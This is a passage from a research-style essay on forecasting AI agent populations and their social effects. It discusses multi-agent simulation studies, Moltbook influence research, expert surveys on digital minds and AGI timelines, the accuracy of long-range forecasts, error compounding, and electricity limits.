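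Johnson also reports that some agents profit from this failure, winning 84% of rounds. But an agent scores a point whenever it holds back and the resource overloads. At least 76 of those 84 percentage points must come from holding back, so these agents were hardly profiting in the ordinary sense.

The study's arithmetic about groups is probably its most durable part. If agents act in blocs, the swings in demand depend on the sum of the squared bloc sizes. That sum is 49 when all seven agents act together and 19 when they split into blocs of three, three and one. The effective number of lineages in an earlier section uses the same kind of sum, so a population of copies that all react alike should also produce large swings in demand at any scale.

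For evidence about more capable models, Johnson cites work by Mori and co-authors, who put GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game and found that larger models did worse. This result is more relevant to a forecast than the experiment with tiny models, and it is worth replicating with models from late 2026.

### Influence on Moltbook

Moltbook gives evidence of how agents behave outside a laboratory. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether its agents learned from each other. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, used votes to separate the most and least popular, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. On average, the agents' posts did not shift toward the popular ones, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random.

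They also compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on somebody else's post. Its later posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Different agents had the most influence from day to day, and no lasting leaders emerged.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, seems to find the opposite. Agents posted more after a popular post, their later posts drifted away from their stated personas, and they adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise mentions research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of posts that got upvotes. The results of *Form Without Function* are closer to those of Li and colleagues: votes carried little information, and agents rarely returned each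 other's attention.

Some of these findings are compatible. An agent can post more often without changing what it says, and it can drift from its persona without moving towards what is popular. A hostile thread affects a reply because the agent reads the thread just before writing, but the agent won't necessarily still be hostile the next day. The claims about upvoted content and community norms are harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' findings. Their method compares the average meaning of many posts, so it could miss an agent that picks up one rule or phrase.

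Overall, agents on Moltbook seem to have little lasting influence on each other, which is a reason to lower the half-point rate assumed in the earlier example, at least for agents with no shared memory and no real goals. *TerraLingua*'s agents, who had notes to build on and needed food to survive, seem to have influenced each other much more.

Humans shaped a good deal of what looked like agent culture. *Form Without Function* found that agents changed their behaviour overnight when their instructions set hard limits, but largely ignored softer advice. The volume of posts and the amount of spam changed with the instructions, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary didn't, which suggests that those habits come from the models' training.

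People could also post directly. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, anyone with an API key (a kind of password for programs) could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of posts that humans wrote or dictated, so a striking post on Moltbook is very weak evidence about what agents do by themselves.

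### What would validate a simulation

In a 2025 review of simulations with language models, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that validation was generally poor. Many studies relied on subjective judgements of whether the agents' behaviour looked believable. This test is particularly weak for language models, because they learn to write believable text whether or not the behaviour it describes is accurate.

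Defenders of the method accept that validation is a problem but don't think it is hopeless. Flint Ashery and colleagues propose looking systematically for differences between agents and people, then correcting for them statistically or keeping human judgements in the process. They also chose a very simple game so that they could trace each result to its cause, but real agents do much more than pick letters. *AIvilization* has a richer economy, but its rules, users and models all affect the outcome at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused a result.

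Better validation still wouldn't show that a result will apply to future models. The newest model in the naming experiments, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024, and Meta's three successive Llama models already gave very different results for committed minorities. The threshold didn't rise or fall steadily from one version to the next, so forecasters have no trend to extend, even cautiously.

### Should a simulation move a forecast?

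Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that, by the end of 2030, a group making up less than 5% of the agents on some large platform will have overturned a convention that most of the others followed. The committed-minority experiment is relevant, and the checklist below can help the forecaster decide how much weight to give it.

| Question | Answer for the committed-minority experiment |
|---|---|
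| Could a different result have changed the forecast? | Yes. If every model had needed a large minority, small groups would look less powerful. |
| Would simple rule-followers give the same result? | Partly. Mathematical models predict thresholds of 10–40%, but not 2% or 67%. |
| Does it hold for other models? | Only loosely. Minorities can win, but the size they need varies enormously. |
| Are the agents like those in the forecast? | Not very. They are copies of one model choosing between two meaningless letters. |
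| Could recall of published research explain it? | Probably not, since models that recognise the game recommend sticking with a successful choice. |
| Do real agents show the same thing? | Not yet. Lasting influence between agents on Moltbook looks weak. |

These answers support a small increase in the claim's probability. If the experiment's results are 1.3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.56 and the probability from 30% to 36%. The 1.3 is a judgement, but the checklist answers are reasons to keep it close to 1. An experiment in which 5% of agents reliably changed how several different models did real work together might justify a factor of 4, which would raise the probability to 63%.

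## Asking experts

A forecaster who wants to estimate when a computer system will first have subjective experience can ask people who have thought about the question, a method called expert elicitation. There are no past cases to extrapolate from, and simulations can't show the answer because nobody knows how to tell whether a simulated agent has subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about whether digital minds will exist, how fast they would multiply and how the public would react.

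### Writing the questions

Suppose a researcher asks 50 experts whether digital minds will be common in the future, and 35 say yes. Some of them may be thinking of a thousand minds in 2035 and others of a trillion in 2300. A useful question needs a definition, a number and a date. It also needs to separate doubts about how soon the first digital mind will exist from doubts about how quickly they will multiply after that, since either could lead an expert to give a late date for a billion of them.

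Surveys can ask experts to assume that a development will happen and to forecast only what follows. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point reach a high, roughly human level of intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

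Experts can also give a range instead of a single best guess. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. For many questions, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The median expert gave a 50% chance that generative AI would assist at least 18% of American work hours in 2030, and a 75% chance that it would assist at least 9%.

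The same question shows how a number in the wording can influence the answers, an effect called anchoring. Panellists saw a current figure of 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who expected ninefold growth would have answered 18% after seeing the first figure and 37% after seeing the second.

Some outcomes have no official measure, so the designers need a rule for deciding what happened. The institute sometimes lets its own panel decide, and asks experts to predict what the panel will say. These forecasts are easy to misreport. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as "rapid", but the institute first announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" could still be certain that most won't. After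 readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

Written reasons help to catch misunderstandings among the experts. Caviola and Saad asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does "almost all economically valuable tasks" at least as well as people do. One participant took "almost all" to mean 99% of US jobs. Another pointed out that a system might be able to do the work without anyone employing it. After reaching a later question about brain simulations, one participant wanted to raise an earlier answer, which suggests that the order of the questions mattered.

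In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This can correct simple mistakes, but people may move their answers towards the middle just to avoid standing out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes repeated panels as another partial remedy for the weaknesses of surveys. If the same people answer again a year later, a change in the results can't come from having recruited different people.

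### When digital minds might exist

Caviola and Saad's participants were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Digital minds included brain simulations as well as AI systems, but participants were to count only those that originate from Earth and have at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human.

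The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that one will ever exist. The median probability that one will exist by 2030 was 20%, rising to 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Some participants lowered their estimates to allow for a catastrophe that would stop anyone from creating digital minds.

Participants thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience, with median estimates of 88% and 70%. But they gave machine learning a 50% chance of producing the first digital mind and brain simulations only 15%, mainly because companies are already investing heavily in machine learning. These estimates give little support to Hanson's premise that brain emulations (ems) come first.

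### Welfare capacity

For the questions about growth, Caviola and Saad asked how long it would take all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. A being's welfare capacity is how much good or harm can happen to it in a way that matters morally for its own sake. It doesn't measure how well the being's life is going, so a billion blissful minds and a billion miserable ones could have the same total welfare capacity.

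The total measures capacity, so a mind with 1,000 times a human's capacity adds as much as 1,000 minds with the human amount. The capacity of a billion humans could therefore belong to a billion digital minds or to a million. The median participant expected minds above the 1,000-fold level to account for 10% of digital minds' welfare. In a separate post, Caviola and Saad instead expect such minds to account for most of it, if digital minds exist at all.

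Participants also had to leave smaller minds out of the total. Ten billion short-lived minds, each with a hundredth of a human's capacity, would together match 100 million humans. The omission could be large, since so many AI instances last only minutes. One participant expected simpler minds to match humanity's total within a year or two of appearing.

Caviola and Saad gave no rule for telling one mind from another. Using a total avoids part of that problem, but where the boundary is drawn still affects whether a mind reaches the human-level threshold. If a model's experiences are spread thinly over millions of conversations, each conversation may fall below the human level even though the model as a whole would be far above it.

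### Medians, means and "never"

Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their answers, in years after its creation, were:

| Humans matched | Median | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

The medians and means differ so much because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or millennia. Suppose nine experts answer 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 800 years, and a tenth answers "never". The median of the ten answers is 5 years. The mean of the nine numbers is 94 years, but it would be 6 without the 800.

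Caviola and Saad coded "never" as 10,000 years for the medians. Any very large number would give the same median, as long as fewer than half of the experts say "never". The mean, however, depends on the number chosen. In the example, it would be about 1,085 years if "never" counted as 10,000 years and about 100,000 years if it counted as a million. Leaving out the "never" answers, as Caviola and Saad did for their means, avoids this arbitrary choice but removes the most sceptical experts from the average.

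It seems better to ask for the probability that something will ever happen, and then for the date if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such a question about AGI, with a stricter definition than Caviola and Saad's. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year for AGI was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. An expert with these views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065, so the probability passes 50% between those years.

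One expert's median can also hide several very different futures. A participant in the digital minds survey imagined society creating a million digital minds within five years without realising it. People might then notice and stop, which would delay reaching a billion by hundreds of years. The minds might instead want to reproduce and pass a billion within another couple of years, or a catastrophe might destroy the infrastructure they need. The median time to a billion minds would be about seven years if the fast future had a probability of 51%, but hundreds of years if it had a probability of 49%.

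### What the condition and the sample do

As one participant warned, assuming that machine learning produces a digital mind by 2040 makes rapid growth more likely. If ordinary methods can produce one that soon, digital minds are probably fairly easy to make, and operators already have the chips to run many copies.

The growth figures also apply only to a scenario that the median participant gave less than a 50% chance. For example, an expert might give a 40% chance of a digital mind by 2040, be sure that it would be a machine-learning system, and give five years as the median time to match a billion humans. That expert gives only a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the first digital mind arrives by 2040 and that digital minds reach the capacity of a billion humans within five years of that.

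The answers also depend on who is asked. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among both AI experts and digital minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median participant spent 68 minutes on the survey, and someone who finds the subject absurd is unlikely to spend that long on it. Müller and Bostrom found a similar gap on their 30-year question, where the median was 90% among people from AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers.

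But recruitment may not explain the dates, because Caviola and Saad report roughly similar results from a larger survey by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and others. In that survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median 25% probability of AI systems with subjective experience by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The figures for 838 members of the US public were 30% and 60%. The comparison is only approximate because the larger survey left out brain simulations and set no minimum welfare capacity. It also doesn't test the growth figures.

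Caviola and Saad also asked participants to guess the median answers of their own expert groups. The quarter who guessed best expected a billion humans' worth of capacity within two years instead of five. This is weak evidence for faster growth. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and people may guess well simply because they know who took the survey.

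### Testing the trillion

One participant argued that when the first digital mind is created, there might already be enough computing power for a trillion. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the brain anchor used earlier, a trillion minds would need 10^27 FLOP/s, about 45,000 times the earlier estimate of 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s for one developer in 2030. Reaching that would take nearly 5 years at tenfold annual growth, nearly 12 at 2.5-fold and about 26 at 1.5-fold. A billion minds would need 45 times the 2030 figure, which would take under two years at tenfold growth and about four at 2.5-fold.

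These times start in 2030, while the participants' ten years start with the first digital mind. If that mind appears in 2040 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year from 2030, there would be enough compute for a trillion less than two years after it appears. The median forecast is therefore possible as far as compute is concerned, provided that growth stays well above the slower rates expected after 2030.

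However, the tenfold rate is doubtful. The participant combined 4.6-fold annual growth in the compute used to train AI systems with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips by using a larger share of that supply. Better algorithms help only if a digital mind can run on less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Software that does a task with less computation might also do it with less experience, or none.

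Electricity is a bigger obstacle. An H100 chip does about 10^15 FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts, so a trillion minds running on one H100 each would need 700 terawatts, about 200 times what the world's power stations now generate. At 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses, they would still need nearly six times current generation. A billion minds would need about a fifth of current generation on H100s, and less than 1% at 20 watts each. The five-year median of a billion is therefore much easier to defend than the ten-year median of a trillion, which requires far more electricity, far more efficient hardware, or minds with much more welfare capacity per chip.

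### Belief, rights and politics

Under the same assumption about the first digital mind, participants also forecast how society would look ten years after its creation:

| Outcome | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who support basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who also support civil rights | 30% |
| Chance that digital minds' rights are one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |
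| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds consistently claim to have positive or negative experiences | 88% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 consistently claim to deserve civil rights | 70% |

Participants disagreed widely about political conflict. The median answer was 37.5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 59 percentage points. Some participants expected digital minds to argue persuasively for themselves, which animals can't do. Others expected people to resist granting rights if it meant losing money or control, or expected companies to train digital minds not to ask for rights.

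The 60% figure for public belief looks high. Caviola and Saad cite an experiment in which people imagined that all relevant experts were sure that certain very human-like AI systems had subjective experience. Most still doubted that the systems would have much of it. Years of daily conversation with such systems might change more minds than an imagined expert consensus, but so far that is speculation.

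What AI systems say about themselves may not settle whether they have experiences. The median participant expected 14% of AI systems designed for conversation to claim experiences falsely, and 11.5% of digital minds to deny theirs. If there were 100 million conversational systems, 10 million of them digital minds, and every digital mind that didn't deny its experiences claimed to have them, there would be 14 million false claims and fewer than 9 million true ones.

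### AI companions

AI companionship is easier to forecast because people already use chatbots for it. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 6% of American adults use AI every day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. The median expert expected 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The public expected 20% by 2040, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*.

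Newer surveys disagree about how many people already use AI for companionship or emotional support. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University, found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. Shimabukuro (2026) contrasts this with a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and only 4% for companionship. Against these figures, the 2030 forecast of 15% might look far too low or much too high, but neither survey's headline figure measures daily use. Scoring the forecast would require repeating the panel's own question.

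The 30% forecast for 2040 also shouldn't replace the invented figure in the fertility example, where 30% of young adults used companions heavily. Someone who spends five minutes each morning asking a chatbot for advice is a daily user but may have an ordinary social life.

Some survey questions are too vague to score. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) found that 38% of American chatbot users thought it very or somewhat likely that language models would form deep relationships with humans within a decade. This result is useful evidence about attitudes, but people could disagree in 2035 about whether such relationships had formed.

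### Where experts, superforecasters and the public differ

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys the American public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked all three groups about AI's effects in the United States over the next 20 years:

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
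| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts are more optimistic than the public about some effects of AI but not others. They are much more hopeful about problem-solving but just as worried about relationships. Superforecasters are almost evenly split on relationships. Stanford HAI likewise reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, but both groups expect it to harm personal relationships and elections.

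Experts and the public also differ in how much change they expect. In the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

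Differences within a group of experts can matter as much as those between groups. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose two experts expect companionship rates of 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between them and the variance within each forecast are both 100, so the combined standard deviation is √200, or about 14 points. Reporting only the spread of the experts' best guesses would give 10 points and leave out half of the variance.

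## Judging how far ahead the forecasts can be trusted

The spread of experts' answers shows how uncertain they are, but not how often such experts turn out to be right. Nobody can check forecasts of 2050 yet, so the best evidence comes from old long-range forecasts on other subjects.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

In 2019 the researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts have been and found very little he could use. His report for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, describes the obstacles. One is that some forecasts are too vague to judge clearly. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so they were right if excellent chess makes a machine high-IQ, and probably wrong otherwise.

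Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. A follow-up study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources to check this against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities, which makes it hard to judge whether the forecasters were overconfident. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. The forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies ever went back to check the results.

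It is also hard to tell whether a successful forecast took any skill. In 1980, forecasters expected the world population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.2 billion, so the forecast was only 3% too high. Extrapolating the growth rate of the early 1970s, roughly 2% a year, would have given 6.7 billion, or 9% too high. The forecasters beat this simple extrapolation, but population momentum made the task fairly easy. Demographers are less sure about longer periods, as the UN's revised odds of a population peak this century show.

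### Twenty-five years of world politics

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these problems. The study scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups gave probabilities that particular countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

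The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. These are the average scores:

| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
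| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column is for an imaginary forecaster who gave every case a probability equal to how often such changes later happened. Nobody knew those frequencies at the time, so beating this forecaster is an achievement.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' 25-year error was half that of the base rate. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, they did no better than the generalists. Both groups' errors were about a third smaller than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25 years.

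*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, looks only at how well the forecasters ranked the cases. Given one country that later declared itself a nuclear power and one that didn't, the specialists' 25-year forecasts would rank the pair correctly about 97% of the time and the generalists' 89%. On borders, even the 5-year forecasts would rank a pair correctly only 86% of the time.

So useful 25-year forecasts are possible, but this is a small and favourable sample. Tetlock deliberately chose things that change slowly, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The period was also fairly calm. In 1997 the specialists gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, compared with 13% among the generalists. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one.

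Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists may have done better on weapons because building a bomb follows well-understood engineering, while border changes depend on politics. If so, forecasts of chips and electricity should stay useful for longer than forecasts of laws, families or beliefs. This seems plausible, but two subjects over a few decades are weak evidence.

The record of forecasts about AI itself is discouraging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

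### How error grows

Small errors in the growth rate also compound in forecasts of a growing population. An error of 0.1 order of magnitude in the annual rate, or a factor of about 1.26, is roughly the difference between 2-fold and 2.5-fold growth, two of the rates used in the earlier projections.

A yearly error of 0.1 orders of magnitude adds up to 0.1 × T orders of magnitude after T years if it is in the same direction every year. If the yearly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total is 0.1 × √T.

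| Years ahead | Same direction every year | Independent each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 order (1.3-fold) | 0.1 order (1.3-fold) |
| 10 | 1 order (10-fold) | 0.3 order (2-fold) |
| 30 | 3 orders (1,000-fold) | 0.55 order (3.5-fold) |

The first column is probably closer to the truth for AI, because the causes of error persist. A forecaster who overestimates how fast chip factories can expand will probably overestimate it again the following year. A more realistic calculation includes both kinds of error. If b is the typical size of the persistent error and s that of the independent yearly error, the typical total is

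√((b × T)² + s² × T)

With b at 0.05 and s at 0.1, this gives 0.6 orders (4-fold) after 10 years and 1.6 orders (40-fold) after 30.

The starting estimate may be wrong too. If it is off by a factor of ten, a persistent growth error of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year would take 10 years to match that error, while growth errors of the same size that are independent from year to year would typically take 100. So a better count of today's AI systems would improve short forecasts much more than long ones, unless growth errors mostly cancel.

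Errors in the growth rate matter far less in forecasts of human population. If the forecast rate is wrong by 0.2 percentage points in the same direction every year, the total is off by only 6% after 30 years.

### Why this subject is harder

These calculations assume that growth will keep working in roughly the same way. A world with many AI systems could break that assumption, partly because no society has ever had workers that employers could copy. Forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before, but here they have only imperfect analogies. Two reasonable comparisons for the spread of AI workers suggest very different speeds. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into large productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

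The meaning of a quantity may also change before the forecast date. For example, someone might forecast that 30% of American households will consist of one person in 2060. If many people live with an AI companion that the law treats as a spouse, the census might count them as couples, and the forecast could fail without anyone living differently. Death could become just as ambiguous if people leave behind software copies that continue to own property and talk to their children. Even "nuclear power" was ambiguous in the political forecasts. India had tested a device in 1974, so Tetlock asked about an open declaration backed by a test explosion. A forecaster can commit to today's definition, but by 2060 it might measure something people no longer care about.

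Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving, and then the industry adopted it as a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Projections of AI's demand for electricity could work the same way if utilities believe them and build the power stations.

Other forecasts become wrong because they are published. Suppose one lineage has a 60% chance of doing most of the world's AI work in 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast, and regulators respond to warnings so that every 10 points of published probability lowers the actual chance by 5 points. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, making the forecast wrong. Publishing 40% would lower the chance from 60% to 40%, so 40% is the only forecast that stays correct after publication. In practice, nobody knows how strongly regulators would respond,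 so it may be clearer to publish two forecasts, one assuming that policy stays the same and one assuming a particular response.

Finally, AI has repeatedly progressed faster than experts forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The AI experts' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low. In a separate series of large surveys, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

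While RAND was preparing the review, four companies released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and each briefly led the rankings on AI tests before the next one overtook it.

Bringing every forecast forward by the same amount would be a mistake, because progress on tests doesn't automatically change how people work. In a controlled trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Forecasters can also overcorrect. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

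### From capabilities to social change

The trial illustrates a gap that affects nearly every forecast of culture or population. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes the date a capable system first exists from the date people widely use it and the date society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

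The survey's forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. No validated model connects these dates. Some of the 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded, but full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

Better capability forecasts can help only to a limited extent, because the delay before society changes is also uncertain. Suppose the date of a capability has a standard deviation of 5 years and the delay has an independent standard deviation of 10. The date of the social change then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2 years. Halving the capability's standard deviation reduces this to 10.3 years, while halving the delay's reduces it to 7.1. So research on how organisations and families adopt AI may improve these forecasts more than another estimate of when human-level AI will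 arrive.

The review rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and predictions of specific dates and economic effects as weak ones. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate it has been. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft and human researchers checked it, so the ratings are best treated as informed opinions.

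### Constraints that would still hold

One reply to this pessimism is that some constraints hold in any society. Computers will always need energy, competitors will try to undercut each other, and the members of a population have to add up to its total. A forecaster could rely on these even if everything else changed.

Energy is the most useful of the three, but it mainly sets an upper limit. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its newer chips. At that rate, a trillion agents would need nearly five times the world's current electricity generation, which rules them out for now. A tenth of current generation could still power about 21 billion agents on those chips, or about 900 million on the older ones. The limit rises whenever chips or models become more efficient.

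Accounting identities can show that a forecast contradicts itself, though not how many systems will run. If someone predicts 100 million human-equivalents, three lineages that supply all of them, and no lineage above 30 million, at least one of the predictions must be wrong. A forecaster who expects the world population to grow while deaths exceed births has also made a mistake, whatever effects AI has.

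Competition is the weakest constraint, because its effects depend on who may copy a model and who owns the chips. In the earlier wage example, those conditions made the difference between almost no extra copies and 400 times as many. Firms will probably still compete in 2060, but we can't infer much about wages or values from that.

The reply is therefore a good reason to keep making forecasts, especially about physical limits. It doesn't justify narrow ranges.

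### What to publish

The records and the error calculations suggest different treatment for different claims:

| Claim | How to publish it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use in 2028 | Probabilities for fairly narrow ranges | Short horizon and good data |
| Human-equivalents in 2030 | Probabilities for orders of magnitude | The measurement is crude |
| People alive in 2055, barring catastrophe | Probabilities | More than half had already been born by 2024 |
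| Human-equivalents in 2060 | Scenarios with stated growth rates | The error could reach several orders of magnitude |
| Family life or religion among many AI systems | Scenarios | No close precedent or reliable theory |
| A single number of digital minds in 2100 | Not at all | No agreed unit and no way to check |

Adding detail to a scenario doesn't make it a forecast, but a forecaster can assign a probability to one precise claim within it, for example that at least five national governments will let an AI system own property by 2040.

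Long-range probabilities should also be consistent with short-range ones. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people whose initial estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates too little for longer periods. A forecaster may have a good reason to depart from the formula, such as expecting the risk to fall, but should state the reason.

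For rare disasters, a logarithmic score is better than the Brier score. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance almost as much as one who gave it 0.1% (0.98 versus 0.998). The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, which gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss unlikely disasters.

### Early indicators

People can learn something about a forecast for 2060 before that year arrives. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes how the forecasting platform Metaculus collected century-long forecasts of measures from the website Our World in Data, using 20 of its professional forecasters and a public tournament. Forecasts of AI populations could use the same approach, with an extra measurement every year or two to score the forecasts against.

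The indicators below cover the main parts of the subject. The thresholds in the last column are judgements, and each forecaster should choose their own before seeing the next reading.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Reason to revise the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in inference capacity | About 3.4-fold | Under 2-fold or over 5-fold for two years |
| Effective number of lineages | Nobody measures it | Below 2 |
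| Web pages with AI text | 24%, up 8 points a year | The share stops rising or its growth doubles |
| American adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | Over 15% before 2030 |
| Running instances that no identifiable person or company pays for | Unknown | Over 1% |
| AI research that AI systems do largely by themselves | No independent figure | Over 50% |

The 50% threshold comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which proposes treating its crossing as a reason to reconsider slow timelines. Companies hold most of the relevant data, so outsiders would need access to their records or a trusted auditor. The review also warns against treating any single threshold as an automatic trigger. AI systems have already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that once looked very hard, and policy barely changed in response.

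Regular scoring can show whether a forecaster's error is persistent or varies independently from year to year. Suppose a forecast of capacity growth has a persistent error of 0.1 order of magnitude a year, plus independent yearly errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. After one year, the forecaster can't tell the two apart. After four years, the average of the independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the persistent error would begin to stand out. The forecaster could then correct the growth rate before the projection was off by more than about a factor of 2.5.

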